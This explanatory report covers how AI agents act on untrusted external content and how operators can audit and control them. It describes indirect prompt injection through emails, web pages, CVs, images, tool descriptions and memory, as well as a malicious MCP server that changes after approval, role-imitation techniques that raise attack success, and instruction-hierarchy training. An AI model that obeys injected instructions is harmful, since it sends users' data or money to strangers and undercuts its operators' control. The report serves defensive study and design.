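# Auditing and controlling AI agents that act on instructions from untrusted external content

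## What is an AI agent, and whose text does it act on?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions step by step and carries them out through software tools. A company might give one access to a mailbox, a customer database and a web browser, and have it answer routine enquiries. The agent reads an incoming email, looks up the customer, checks a delivery firm's website and writes back. Strangers wrote much of what it reads, and any of them can include text worded as an instruction. Auditing such an agent means establishing afterwards what it did and whose instructions it followed, while controlling it means limiting what it can do on instructions from someone with no right to direct it.

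An AI agent combines a language model with external tools, external data sources, a memory and some way of planning, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber security agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies contrast agents with generative AI, which makes text or pictures for a person to use. An agent takes the action itself, often towards a loosely stated goal, and its designers intend it to run without someone watching every step. Some agents start other agents to handle parts of a job. An agent's operator is the organisation that deploys it and sets its permissions.

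### From text to action

A language model is a program that takes a passage of text and produces a plausible continuation, a word or piece of a word at a time. It is trained on a very large body of writing, and further training on conversations makes its continuations take the form of replies. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models ought to behave, describes a model's input as a list of messages. Each message is labeled with its source: OpenAI, the developer of the application, the user, the model itself or a tool.

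The context window is the text a model uses as input when it produces its next output, whatever the source of that text. A model has general knowledge from its training, but anything particular to the present job, such as the customer's name or the operator's refund policy, has to be in the window. When a ChatGPT conversation exceeds the window's maximum length, the software shortens the history, favouring the newest and most relevant parts. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know which parts remain in the window. A complete transcript may therefore include text that the model no longer had when it produced a given output, which makes it harder to work out later why the model did something.

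A model can only produce text. To act, it produces a tool call, a structured request to run a function such as sending a message or querying a database. Other software recognises the request, runs the function and returns the result. Suppose a user asks an agent when an order will arrive and wants a colleague, Priya, to know the date. The work goes round in a loop:

1. The software assembles the context window from the operator's instructions, a list of the available tools with a description of each, and the user's request.
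2. The model reads all of it and chooses an action, here a tool call that searches the mailbox for the supplier's name.
3. The software runs the search, using the access that the operator gave the agent.
4. The software adds the result, a mail from the supplier, to the end of the context window.
5. The model reads the longer text and chooses again. It might open the tracking page that the supplier's mail links to, then write to Priya, then stop.

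The loop ends when the model marks a message as the end of its turn. Nobody wrote this sequence of steps in advance. By the fifth step, the text the model uses to decide whom to write to and what to attach includes the supplier's email. Some of the actions the model can take, such as sending an email or deleting a file, are hard or impossible to undo.

### The Model Context Protocol

An agent needs a way to find out which tools exist and how to call them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used open standard for this, through which AI applications connect to tools and data sources and act for their users. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced it in November 2024. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a security advice paper from the US National Security Agency, already calls it the de facto standard. The project that maintains MCP reports close to half a billion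 downloads a month of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

The NSA uses a travel assistant to explain the process. A traveller types a request into an application. The model interprets it and formulates structured requests, such as for visa rules or flights. The MCP client, which is software in the application, translates each structured request into a message in the standard's format and sends it to an MCP server, a program that offers one or more tools. The server matches the message to the right tool, the tool runs, and the result returns by the same path.

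In a short sample message published with the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol standard, a client asks a server to call a tool named "search" with one argument, the word "otters". Under that version, the tool's name also goes into the message's header, where a gateway (a checkpoint on the network between the client and the server) can read it and decide whether to let the call through. The search term is in the body, which the gateway no longer has to open. A record made at the gateway could therefore list every search an agent ran without showing what it searched for.

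MCP carries text between programs but does not determine whose text the model should obey. The NSA points out that, according to MCP's own documentation, the protocol cannot enforce its security principles. After a user approves a server, the people who run it can also often change what it does or what data it accesses without needing new approval.

### Whose words are in the window

A few minutes into its work, an ordinary office agent may have all of the following in one context window.

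| Text | Who wrote it | May the author give the agent orders? |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's instructions | The organisation that deploys the agent | Yes, within the model developer's rules |
| User's request | The person the agent is working for | Yes, within the operator's instructions |
| Retrieved pages, documents and mail | Whoever published the page or sent the mail | No, unless the operator or user has delegated authority |
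| Tool descriptions | The tool's supplier, possibly a stranger to the operator | No, beyond explaining how to call the tool |
| Tool results | The tool, often passing on other people's text | No, unless the operator or user has delegated authority |
| Memory | Usually the agent, in an earlier session, from whatever it was reading then | No authority of its own |
| Other agents' messages | Another model, perhaps another organisation's | Only as far as the operator or user has delegated |

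The first three rows follow the model developers' own rules fairly closely. OpenAI ranks the sources of instructions in what it calls a chain of command. Its own rules come first, then the instructions of the developer who built the application (roughly what this report calls the operator), then the user's. Quoted text, file attachments, images, tool results and the model's own earlier messages have no authority by default. Anthropic gives authority to much the same parties, and names three "principals" for Claude: Anthropic, the operators who build on its service, and the end users.

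Tool descriptions fit the scheme badly. In OpenAI's format, a system or developer message lists the tools with their documentation, and messages of that type rank high. But if the operator has connected a third party's MCP server, the third party wrote that documentation. Offering the tool doesn't necessarily mean the operator endorses everything the supplier has written in the description or may add later. The wording matters even when the supplier plants no instructions in it, because agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, according to the Australian Signals Directorate.

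An agent's memory can also hide who wrote a piece of text. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a security scan of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, that found an add-on with instructions for the agent to edit its own memory file. Text in that file affects the agent's behaviour in later sessions, when it looks like the agent's own notes and its original source is no longer visible. Messages between agents can hide the source of text in the same way. The NSA lists among MCP's risks that one agent assumes another's output is valid without checking it, so an agent can receive a sentence from a web page as if it were another agent's finding.

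Even the user's row can include text the user didn't write, because the label on a message records the channel it came through. If a user pastes an article into a request, the article carries the user's label even though a stranger wrote it. In one of OpenAI's examples, an article on productivity ends with an instruction to search the user's mail for identity numbers and send them to an outside address. The model should help with the article and ask whether the user intended the instruction.

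All of this describes how models ought to treat the text. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the Model Spec is a target the company's production models do not fully meet, partly because no training can cover every situation that arises in use. Models learn to respect the ranking of authority more or less reliably, but the ranking does not guarantee that they will.

### Untrusted content

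Untrusted content is material an agent reads whose author has no authority to direct the agent. Although "untrusted" usually suggests dishonesty, the only test here is the author's authority. A railway's timetable page is untrusted content even if it is accurate, because the railway has no say in what the agent buys. A supplier might end an email with an honest request for a copy of the contract, meant for a human reader. If the agent sends the contract without the user asking it to, it has followed an instruction from someone it does not work for. The user's own request carries authority even if it rests on a mistake.

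Security researchers define indirect prompt injection as placing instructions in content that an agent will read, so that the agent acts on them. If this works, the agent takes a redirected action, meaning an action that it takes because of untrusted content and that its user did not ask for. A redirected action can also happen without an attacker, as with the supplier's mail.

OpenAI says the model must treat any instructions in such material as information. An agent may report that a page contains an instruction, but should not follow it just because it is there. This rule is harder to apply than to state, because information can properly change what an agent does. If the timetable shows that the 9.40 no longer runs, an agent whose user wants a morning train should book a different one. The timetable then affects the booking without containing any instruction. Material without authority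 must still be able to influence the agent's actions, or there would be no point in letting the agent read it.

Users can also give authority to text they didn't write, sometimes without noticing. Someone who asks a coding agent to add a feature normally expects it to follow the instruction files in the project's folder, even if someone else wrote them. OpenAI therefore asks the model to trust an instruction file in its working folder more than a stray file among the downloads, and not to trust a random web page at all. The model should follow instructions that the user clearly intended and that carry little risk, ignore those unrelated to the task, and ask first when an instruction might be intended but could do serious harm.

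Delegation can also go wrong when someone changes the text after the user has told the agent to follow it. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the agent to follow the security procedures on the company's internal wiki, but an intruder has since altered the page so that its instructions would weaken protection on the company's accounts. OpenAI says the agent should point out the suspicious steps and wait for the user to confirm them.

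### Logging, monitoring, auditing, auditability, accountability

Nian and colleagues begin with an example in which an agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, and drafts and sends an email on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. People use five words almost interchangeably when they discuss what the company should have had in place.

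In ordinary engineering usage, logging is recording events as they happen, for example that the agent queried the database at 14.02 and sent an email at 14.03. Monitoring is watching the system while it runs so that a person or a program can step in, ideally before the email is sent. Nian and colleagues define the other three terms. Auditing is the process of reconstructing what the system did, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility, all from the available evidence. Auditability is a property of a system that produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for that process to succeed. Accountability is the aim, and a system achieves it when an auditor can tell whether the agent kept to policy and, if it did not, who or what was responsible.

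In practice, a system can easily have some of these five without the others. An agent's log may record that it called a database but omit the query and the data returned, so there is logging but very little auditability. A monitor may stop a bad email even though nobody can explain why the agent wrote it. An auditor can spend a week investigating the disclosed email with everyone's full cooperation and still find the evidence inconclusive, in which case the company has had an audit but its system was not auditable. Nian and colleagues make a similar point about observability, the engineers' word for being able to see a system's workings from outside. With observability, an operator can see that something happened, but may not be able to tell what happened or who was responsible. Their definition of auditability has five separate conditions, ranging from whether the record contains the action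 to whether anyone could have altered the record since.

Their central claim is that "no agent system can be accountable without auditability". This is close to true by definition, since they define accountability as something an auditor can determine from evidence. In law and in everyday speech, a company can answer for its agent's email without anyone working out how the agent came to send it. Under their narrower definition, however, accountability requires the evidence to exist before anyone knows they will need it. If no part of the system kept the text that was in the context window when the agent wrote the email, and no trace survives elsewhere, a later investigation cannot recover it.

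## How does an agent differ from a fixed software integration?

A company that receives supplier invoices by email can automate paying them with a fixed integration, a program that links two systems by steps and data fields its developers set in advance. It can also give the job to an agent with access to the same mailbox, ledger and bank account.

### Two ways to pay an invoice

The fixed integration starts when an email arrives with a PDF attached. The program extracts five fields from the PDF: the supplier number, invoice number, order number, date and amount. It finds the order in the company's ledger and checks that the supplier and amount match and that the company hasn't already paid. If the checks pass, it calls its one payment function, which takes the supplier's bank account from the ledger. If a field is missing or a check fails, the program puts the invoice in a queue for a clerk.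 It doesn't use the text of the email, even if that text mentions a late delivery or a new bank account.

The agent has a general instruction to pay valid invoices when they fall due, and tools for using the mailbox, the ledger and the payment system. When an invoice arrives without an order number, the agent finds the number in an email from March, looks up the order and sees that the invoice is £40 higher. It writes to the supplier to ask why, reads the reply that the difference is a delivery charge, and pays. The fixed integration would have left this invoice for a clerk, so a company might prefer the agent. But the supplier's reply has helped determine whether the company pays the extra £40.

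Microsoft offers an agent for the earlier part of this work, up to the purchase invoice. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview (preview)* describes an eleven-step process that begins with the vendor's email. During that process, the agent works through the accounting software's pages much as a human user would, selecting buttons and filling in fields. Microsoft says that the steps "aren't hardcoded" and that the AI decides each one from its context. If the software displays an error message, the agent can read it and try a different input.

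### Choosing the next step

Developers wrote every step of the fixed integration before the first invoice arrived. The agent's model chooses the steps during the run, so the choices depend on text that didn't exist when the operator approved the agent. The agent also accepts a much wider range of input. If the amount field contains a sentence instead of a number, the fixed integration rejects the invoice, while the agent reads the sentence.

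A reviewer can list every sequence of calls the fixed integration could make. It can stop because a field is missing, check the ledger and stop, or check the ledger and pay. Suppose the operator gives the agent seven more tools, including a calendar, a contract archive and web search. If the model can call any of the ten tools at each of six steps, there are 10⁶, or one million, possible sequences. With ten steps there are ten billion. These figures leave out the arguments (the values that go into each call), and an email tool accepts almost any address and any text.

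The large number of possible sequences is weak evidence that an agent differs from an ordinary program. Most of the million sequences are pointless, such as six calendar lookups in a row, and an ordinary program with a loop can also follow more paths than anyone could list. But a reviewer can confirm from the program's code that payment always follows the ledger check, without listing every path. Instructing an agent to check the ledger first makes that order likely, but doesn't guarantee it unless software outside the model blocks unchecked payments. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that agents may chain tools in unanticipated sequences, turning a minor error into a major one.

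The NSA's May 2026 paper on MCP lists dynamic tool invocation, implicit trust and context sharing among the risks that established defences do not adequately address. Dynamic tool invocation means that an agent can call new tools while it is running. An invoice in Danish kroner might lead the agent to a currency converter that nobody considered when approving the agent. Implicit trust between agents would matter if one agent read the invoices and reported "supplier verified", and another paid without checking. Context sharing can let material from one task leak into another when context windows are long-lived or overlap. If one window serves a whole morning's invoices, a remark in the first supplier's email may still be there when the model handles the ninth, whereas the fixed integration overwrites its five fields each time.

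The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) removed sessions, so the protocol itself no longer carries information from one request to the next. This does not clear the model's context window. If a tool has to remember something between calls, such as an open batch of payments, MCP's recommended approach is now for the tool to return an identifier, which the model copies into its later calls. The model therefore has to keep track of the identifier, whereas a fixed integration would store it in an ordinary variable.

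### The same invoice twice

If the fixed integration processes the same invoice twice, with the ledger in the same state, it will normally do the same thing both times. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, tested how consistently agents behave when they repeat a task. Six models each attempted 19 tasks ten times, for a total of 1,140 runs. The tasks included finding an email and scheduling a meeting. The ten simulated tools always returned the same result for the same call, so any variation came from the models.

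Yagubyan scored each pair of runs by how closely their tool calls matched. A pair scored 1 if both runs called the same tools in the same order, and less for each call one would have to add, remove or replace to make them match. For example, a run that checks the ledger and pays scores 0.67 against one that checks the ledger, sends an email and pays. The average score was 0.87. Agreement on the calls' arguments was lower, at 0.69, and fewer than 5 per cent of the final replies matched exactly.

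Most of the variation in arguments did no harm, because a different search phrase or date format usually led to the same outcome. Variation in the choice of tools mattered more. When a model called tools consistently on a task, 90 per cent of runs were correct, compared with 61 per cent when it was less consistent. Agreement on arguments fell to 0.52 for deliberately vague requests, and "pay valid invoices" is fairly vague. In a real mailbox, a differently worded search can also return a different email, and the model bases its next choice on that email. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be more consistent.

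An agent can act differently on prompts that appear identical. The Australian Signals Directorate attributes this to randomness in the model, differences in the context window and changes in the agent's environment. An auditor who reruns the agent on a disputed invoice may therefore see it handle the invoice correctly and still not know why it went wrong the first time.

### Permission granted once

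The fixed integration runs under an account that can read the mailbox, read the ledger and call the payment function. Someone checks these permissions before the program goes live. That check stays fairly informative as long as the code and the company's rules don't change, because the program uses each permission for only one purpose. The agent may have a similar account, but it can use each permission for different purposes from one call to the next. With permission to send email, it can ask a supplier about a delivery charge or send a copy of the ledger to a stranger.

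The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that fixed permission checks often miss the context in which an agent later makes decisions. If the system checks permissions only at start-up, an attacker can exploit a stale "allow". In one of their scenarios, an agent that sorts customer support tickets includes a third-party scheduling component, and the organisation grants it broad access at start-up. After an attacker compromises the component, the agent still relies on its stored authorisations and can call sensitive account-management functions that should require a new check for every request.

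Checking permissions again at every call would fix the staleness, but not necessarily the missing context. If the agent is allowed to pay a particular supplier, the payment system's permission check will pass whether the agent is acting on a valid invoice or on a sentence in a stranger's email. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning that someone without the program's legitimate authority induces it to use that authority for them.

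Another of the agencies' scenarios resembles the invoice example. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates the permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the workflow can then change contracts and approve payments, and the audit logs look legitimate because the actions appear under the agent's trusted identity. Both scenarios are illustrations rather than reported incidents. An agent can use any of its permissions in its ordinary work. A fixed integration can also have too much access, but an attacker would usually need to find a flaw in the program or steal its credentials to use the excess.

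### Changes after approval

When developers build a fixed integration, they choose which functions it will call. In its design advice for agents, Microsoft draws a similar contrast between API plugins, which provide simple, static connections to a service, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which provides a changing set of tools that other developers may own and maintain. The current MCP documentation describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and call them automatically. A server's list of tools may change over time, but notices of changes are optional and go only to clients that have asked for them. Clients can also work for a while from a stored copy of the list.

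A fixed integration never reads a tool's description, so changing the description does not affect it, but the same change can alter what an agent does. The NSA recounts a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious MCP server to an agent that also used a trusted WhatsApp server. The malicious server presented a harmless instruction at installation, when a review would have found nothing wrong. It switched to a harmful instruction after its second use, which led the client to expose the user's messages.

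*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often MCP servers change in the official public registry, where developers list them by name. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51 per cent had changed their description, software packages or network addresses between versions. About 41 per cent had made at least one change that left every identifier the same. In 370 cases, the server had moved to a different host under its old name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a migration from a takeover. Kraishan also scanned the code of 14,353 servers for openly hostile instructions in tool descriptions and found none, though the scan could have missed disguised ones.

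Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, found less change in the same registry. About three-quarters of the entries never changed over 89 days, and only 12 per cent changed within 30 days. The two studies' results are closer than they first appear, because Kraishan's 51 per cent excludes servers that had published only one version. The servers that changed make up about 21 per cent of all 21,643 in the registry.

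Neither study measures changes in the tools themselves, because the registry does not record tool definitions. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents cope with successive versions of MCP servers, found that 32.5 per cent of the initial tools had changed by the latest version and another 22.1 per cent had been withdrawn. A tool's behaviour can also change while its server's version number stays the same. *ProbeID* (2026) repeatedly sent the same requests to tools on 16 servers and compared the answers with the original ones. From 22 days onward, the answers of seven tools had drifted, although no server's version number had changed. Drift is not always a fault, since one of the tools reports current conditions and should give new answers.

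A fixed integration that used these services would also receive the changed answers. If the layout of an answer changed, it would probably stop with an error, whereas an agent might read the new text and carry on. If only a figure changed, either could use the wrong figure without anyone noticing.

The operator may also change the model. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) found that newer models can break an agent's workflow, so some teams keep older models running alongside the new ones. After an upgrade, an earlier permission review still shows what the agent is allowed to do, but it is less useful for predicting what the agent is likely to do.

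### Old flaws and typed interfaces

Ordinary software has also treated data as commands, as when text typed into a web form runs as part of a database query. The NSA gives the example of MCP-Inspector, a program for testing MCP servers, which accepted unverified input that let attackers run code on the machine. The NSA describes the flaw, which the developers fixed in version 0.14.1, as a well-known weakness that had returned in a new setting. An invoice integration with a faulty PDF reader could be more dangerous than a carefully limited agent.

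The agent's tools also limit what it can do. Every Model Context Protocol (MCP) tool has a schema, a formal description of the arguments it accepts, and the MCP documentation requires servers to validate all inputs. If the payment tool accepts only a supplier number and an amount, it will reject a paragraph of text. If it also looks up the bank account in the ledger, as the fixed integration does, new bank details in an email cannot directly change where the money goes.

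However, a schema checks only the form of a call, and a payment to the wrong supplier can have the right form. If the agent can also edit supplier records, it might enter the new bank details in the ledger and then pay the invoice. Both calls would pass the schema's checks, and the money would go to the wrong account. A schema gives even less protection for an email tool, because the body of an email has to accept free text.

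### How much the model decides

Many products called agents are closer to fixed integrations than the name suggests. Pan and colleagues studied 20 agent systems in detail and found that 16 followed workflows their developers had defined in advance. One handles insurance approvals by looking up the patient's coverage, reviewing medical necessity and identifying risks, always in that order. The model decides how to complete each task but not which task comes next. In their wider survey, 68 per cent of deployed agents ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47 per cent for fewer than five. Only one of the 20 systems studied in detail explored freely, in an isolated test environment.

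These figures come from April to November 2025, and the respondents probably came disproportionately from the researchers' own professional networks. Pan and colleagues advise against treating the figures as fixed estimates of how common each design is. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) describes a design that gives agents more freedom. On six of the 30 products it covers, the agents that customers build often start in response to an event, such as a new email, and run without human involvement during the task. An invoice agent that watches a mailbox could work this way.

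A workflow can have a fixed structure and still give the model control over the most important step. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026), a study of designs on the automation platform n8n, distinguishes workflows by which checks, if any, come between the model's output and an outside action. For example, a developer might let the model's output trigger an invoice payment directly, add a rule that allows only amounts below £500, or require a person to approve each payment. All three designs could use the same model and tools.

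Microsoft's agent has a lot of freedom to prepare an invoice but much less to complete one. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, it only creates drafts and never posts an invoice to the accounts by itself. Creating a vendor and turning a draft into a purchase invoice both require human approval. The agent has its own user identity, and an administrator sets its permissions. A misleading PDF could therefore affect a draft's contents, but a person would still have to approve the draft before it became an invoice. Microsoft says in the preview documentation that it intends to make some steps in the process optional, so this balance can shift.

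The remaining difference lies in where a model's output selects a tool or fills in an argument, because untrusted content can affect the action at those points. The fixed invoice integration has no such points, and a supplier can influence it only through five fields from the PDF. Microsoft's agent has many while it prepares a draft, but a human approves the invoice before it is final. The free invoice agent has one at every step, including the payment. Its operator can approve a set of tools, permissions and schemas in advance, but cannot work out from them which payment the agent will make after reading a particular email.

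## How do injected instructions redirect an agent?

The operator's instructions, the clerk's request and the supplier's email all reach the invoice agent's model as one sequence of tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model takes as input. The software adds markers to show whether each message came from the operator, the user or a tool, but these markers are tokens too. Training makes a model more likely to treat the text after a tool marker as information rather than instructions, but nothing enforces this. An operating system, by contrast, blocks a program from opening a forbidden file whatever the program's request contains.

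### Source and style

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied what models use to tell one source from another. They wrapped identical passages of web text in five kinds of marker: system, user, the model's own reasoning, its reply and tool output. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the marker from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers.

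Next they applied the classifier to real conversations after putting tool markers around what users had written. The style of the text influenced the classifier more than the markers did. Across four models, it gave an average probability of 76 to 88 per cent that the text came from a user, and never more than 20 per cent that it came from a tool.

Injected text can redirect an agent by imitating a source the model trusts. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to send out a private file while it summarised a web page, keeping the command the same and varying the text around it. The attempts succeeded 2 per cent of the time when a classifier rated the command least like a user's words, and 70 per cent of the time when it rated the command most like them. In a separate test, they reworded injected text to remove the imitation but keep the argument, and success fell from 61 to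 10 per cent. The classifier results come from models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger models may be better at telling sources apart.

Even a model that always knew where a message came from would still have to work out whether to treat it as an instruction. According to *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026), a message "is not inherently an instruction or data". The same email can be plain information in one context and, in another, amount to a request for project details that the operator has forbidden the agent to share.

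### From an email to a payment

An indirect injection takes effect in four stages. In the first, someone places text where an agent will read it. An attacker can do this to the invoice agent without breaking into anything, because the company gives suppliers an address for invoices and the agent opens what arrives there.

The agent then retrieves the text during an ordinary task. A clerk asks it to process the morning's invoices, and opening the email is part of that job. The attack doesn't require the clerk to be careless or the attacker to be present.

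At the third stage, the model treats the text as an instruction, though it may do so on one run and not on the next. The text need not look like a command. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the use of a plausible pretext to manipulate people. Recognising such a message is as hard as recognising a lie, and the agent often lacks the context that would expose it. For example, the agent has good reason to act on a genuine email about a £40 delivery charge, and a false one might look just like it. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* warns that a vague request from the user increases the risk, probably because more actions then seem part of the task.

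Finally, the model produces a tool call, and the software runs it with the permissions the operator or user gave the agent. The call is correctly formed and comes from the right account. In terms OpenAI borrows from security engineering, an attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Here the mailbox is the source and the payment function is the sink.

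An injection can redirect more than one action, because the model chooses its next action after every result. Poireault (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security, told a conference in June 2026 that an injection used to produce a bad answer but can now set off a chain of actions.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

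*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes direct from indirect injection by who supplies the text. In a direct injection, the application's own user supplies it. For example, if suppliers could chat with the invoice agent, one of them might tell it to ignore the operator's rule against paying in advance. In an indirect injection, a third party supplies the text through a web page or a tool. Jailbreaking instead targets the safety behaviour that developers train into the model. Getting a model to write spam that it would normally refuse to write is jailbreaking, even if no instruction in the context window forbade spam.

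Sources disagree on how jailbreaking relates to direct injection. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a jailbreak as a user's instruction overriding the system's safety rules, which makes it look much like direct injection. The US standards agency NIST once classed jailbreaking as a kind of direct injection, and the software developer Simon Willison objected. He popularised the term "prompt injection" in 2022 and meant it for the mixing of trusted and untrusted text. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (simonw, 2025), he gives a practical reason to keep the terms apart. Developers who think injection means getting a chatbot to embarrass its maker tend to ignore it as somebody else's problem. Auditors also need to distinguish direct from indirect injection, because the user is the obvious suspect after a direct injection but usually a victim after an indirect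 one, when nobody may know who wrote the text.

Direct injection, in which the attacker types the instructions, came first. According to *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026), the security company Preamble reported it privately to OpenAI in May 2022. In February 2023, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) dropped the assumption that the attacker is the person typing. It argued that once an application retrieves text from elsewhere, processing that text is like running a stranger's code. It demonstrated indirect injection on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and purpose-built test applications, and reported that a model given only a goal could sometimes work out how to pursue it. The demonstrations showed that the attack was possible but did not measure how often it would work. Much of what the paper predicted for agents, such as injections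 that persist in memory or spread by email, depended on abilities that few products had in 2023.

### The confused deputy

Programs misused their authority on behalf of others before language models existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, could write debugging output to any file the user named. The engineers had also given the compiler permission to write files in its home directory, because it collected usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

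| Part | Hardy's compiler | The invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deputy | The compiler | The agent |
| Its authority | Permission to write in its home directory | Permission to pay suppliers and edit their records |
| Purpose of that authority | Keeping usage statistics | Paying valid invoices |
| Party without the authority | A user of the compiler | Whoever wrote the email |
| What that party supplies | A file name | Text about a payment |
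| Check that passes | The compiler may write in this directory | The agent may make payments |
| Harm | Lost billing records | Money sent to the wrong account |

Hardy traces the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, its user and its own permission, and no way to indicate which one it was using for a given file. The code was correct when its developers wrote it, but became wrong when someone gave the compiler a new permission. In the same way, a harmless agent that summarises invoices becomes dangerous when an operator lets it pay them. Adding exceptions didn't help much, and the last time Hardy wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they needed fourteen "ands" and "ors".

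His solution was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler would use its own for the statistics, so typing a file's name would no longer give access to the bills. This works because the compiler's code always uses the right capability for each job, whereas an agent's model makes that choice after reading the email, which can influence it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), therefore describes the language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Capabilities could still limit which accounts the agent can pay, but they could not ensure that it pays the right one for the right reason.

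### Entry points

Anything that enters an agent's context window can carry an injection, but what an attacker must do depends on the route. An attacker who publishes a web page has to wait for an agent to retrieve it, while one who sends an email chooses the recipient and the time. Documents can arrive either way, and often the agent's task is to judge them. David C gives the example of a job candidate whose CV hides an instruction telling a recruiter's scoring system to approve the application. The material can also be an image, since many models accept images as input. Rijo describes a test of shopping agents in which changing only a product's picture raised the share of runs that selected the product from 10 to 77 per cent.

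Tool descriptions reach the model before it calls any tool, so an injection in a description can work even if that tool never runs. In the earlier WhatsApp demonstration, the malicious server's description changed how the agent used the WhatsApp tool, which the user had already approved. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) points out that the user never had to approve the malicious tool. Poireault reports that Fogel has seen attacks go more smoothly because the commands the agent needed were already on an approval list.

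Tool results are easy to overlook as a source of injected instructions because the tool itself may be trustworthy. For example, a company's ledger is a reliable program, but its notes field may contain whatever a supplier typed into a registration form.

An injection can spread from one agent to another. The NSA warns that an agent may mistake another agent's output for a prompt instead of treating it as passive content, and that the injection can then cascade through a chain of agents. Greshake and colleagues foresaw mail assistants forwarding an injection to new people, spreading it like a computer worm.

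### Delayed effects

An agent with memory can act on injected text days after reading it. Suppose that on Monday the invoice agent reads an email claiming that one supplier's invoices no longer need an order number. It makes no payment then, but saves the claim as a note about that supplier. On Thursday, an invoice arrives without an order number, and the agent loads its notes and pays it. Deleting the email on Tuesday would not have prevented the payment, and Thursday's invoice may contain nothing suspicious.

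Willison quotes Google researchers who describe the same risk. A summary can hide who wrote the original text, and it can also turn an instruction into a statement, which is harder to spot. SmarterArticles, citing a July 2026 study by the security firm Check Point, reports that attackers have also begun to plant configuration files that agents load and trust across sessions.

A delayed injection has more ways to fail than an immediate one. The agent has to save the text in some form, a later session has to load it, and the model has to act on it even though the context has changed. But once the text is saved, it can affect many tasks without the attacker sending anything more.

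### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, a flaw in which text typed into a web form runs as part of a database query. Developers can prevent this with a parameterised query. When a visitor looks up a supplier, the program sends the database a command with an empty slot for the name, and sends the name separately. The database then only compares what the visitor typed with the names it has stored.

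The NCSC once suggested that prompt injection might be the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). David C now considers the comparison dangerous. A database handles commands and values differently, so developers can enforce a boundary between them. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, so untrusted text anywhere in its input could work as a command. Attack detectors, training and ways of marking data all "overlay" a distinction that the technology lacks. They can make attacks less likely or less harmful, but developers should expect some risk to remain and use ordinary software to restrict what the system can do. As a warning, he notes that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases and before most had fixed the flaw.

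The contrast with databases holds for current models, but it doesn't mean that a model makes no distinction at all. Ye and colleagues could train their classifier only because markers leave a measurable trace on neutral text. Their results suggest that models learn a distinction that an attacker can forge. The results still support David C's practical advice, but they don't show whether better training could make the forgery much harder.

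### Training models to rank instructions

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI write that existing models run every instruction as if it had an operating system's highest level of privilege. They propose an instruction hierarchy, which ranks sources much as OpenAI's chain of command does. A model that never followed lower-ranked text would avoid injection, but it would be much less useful.

The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of example. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts, placed the parts at different ranks, and trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked text. Defence against attempts to extract the system's instructions improved by 63 per cent. Resistance to jailbreaks rose by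 more than 30 per cent, although the training included no jailbreaks. The model also ignored or refused some harmless requests.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking more exactly. Start with every possible response, and go through the instructions in order of rank: system, developer, user, tool. If B is the set of responses still allowed and C is the set that satisfies the next instruction, then

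new B = B ∩ C, if at least one response is in both sets; otherwise B stays as it was.

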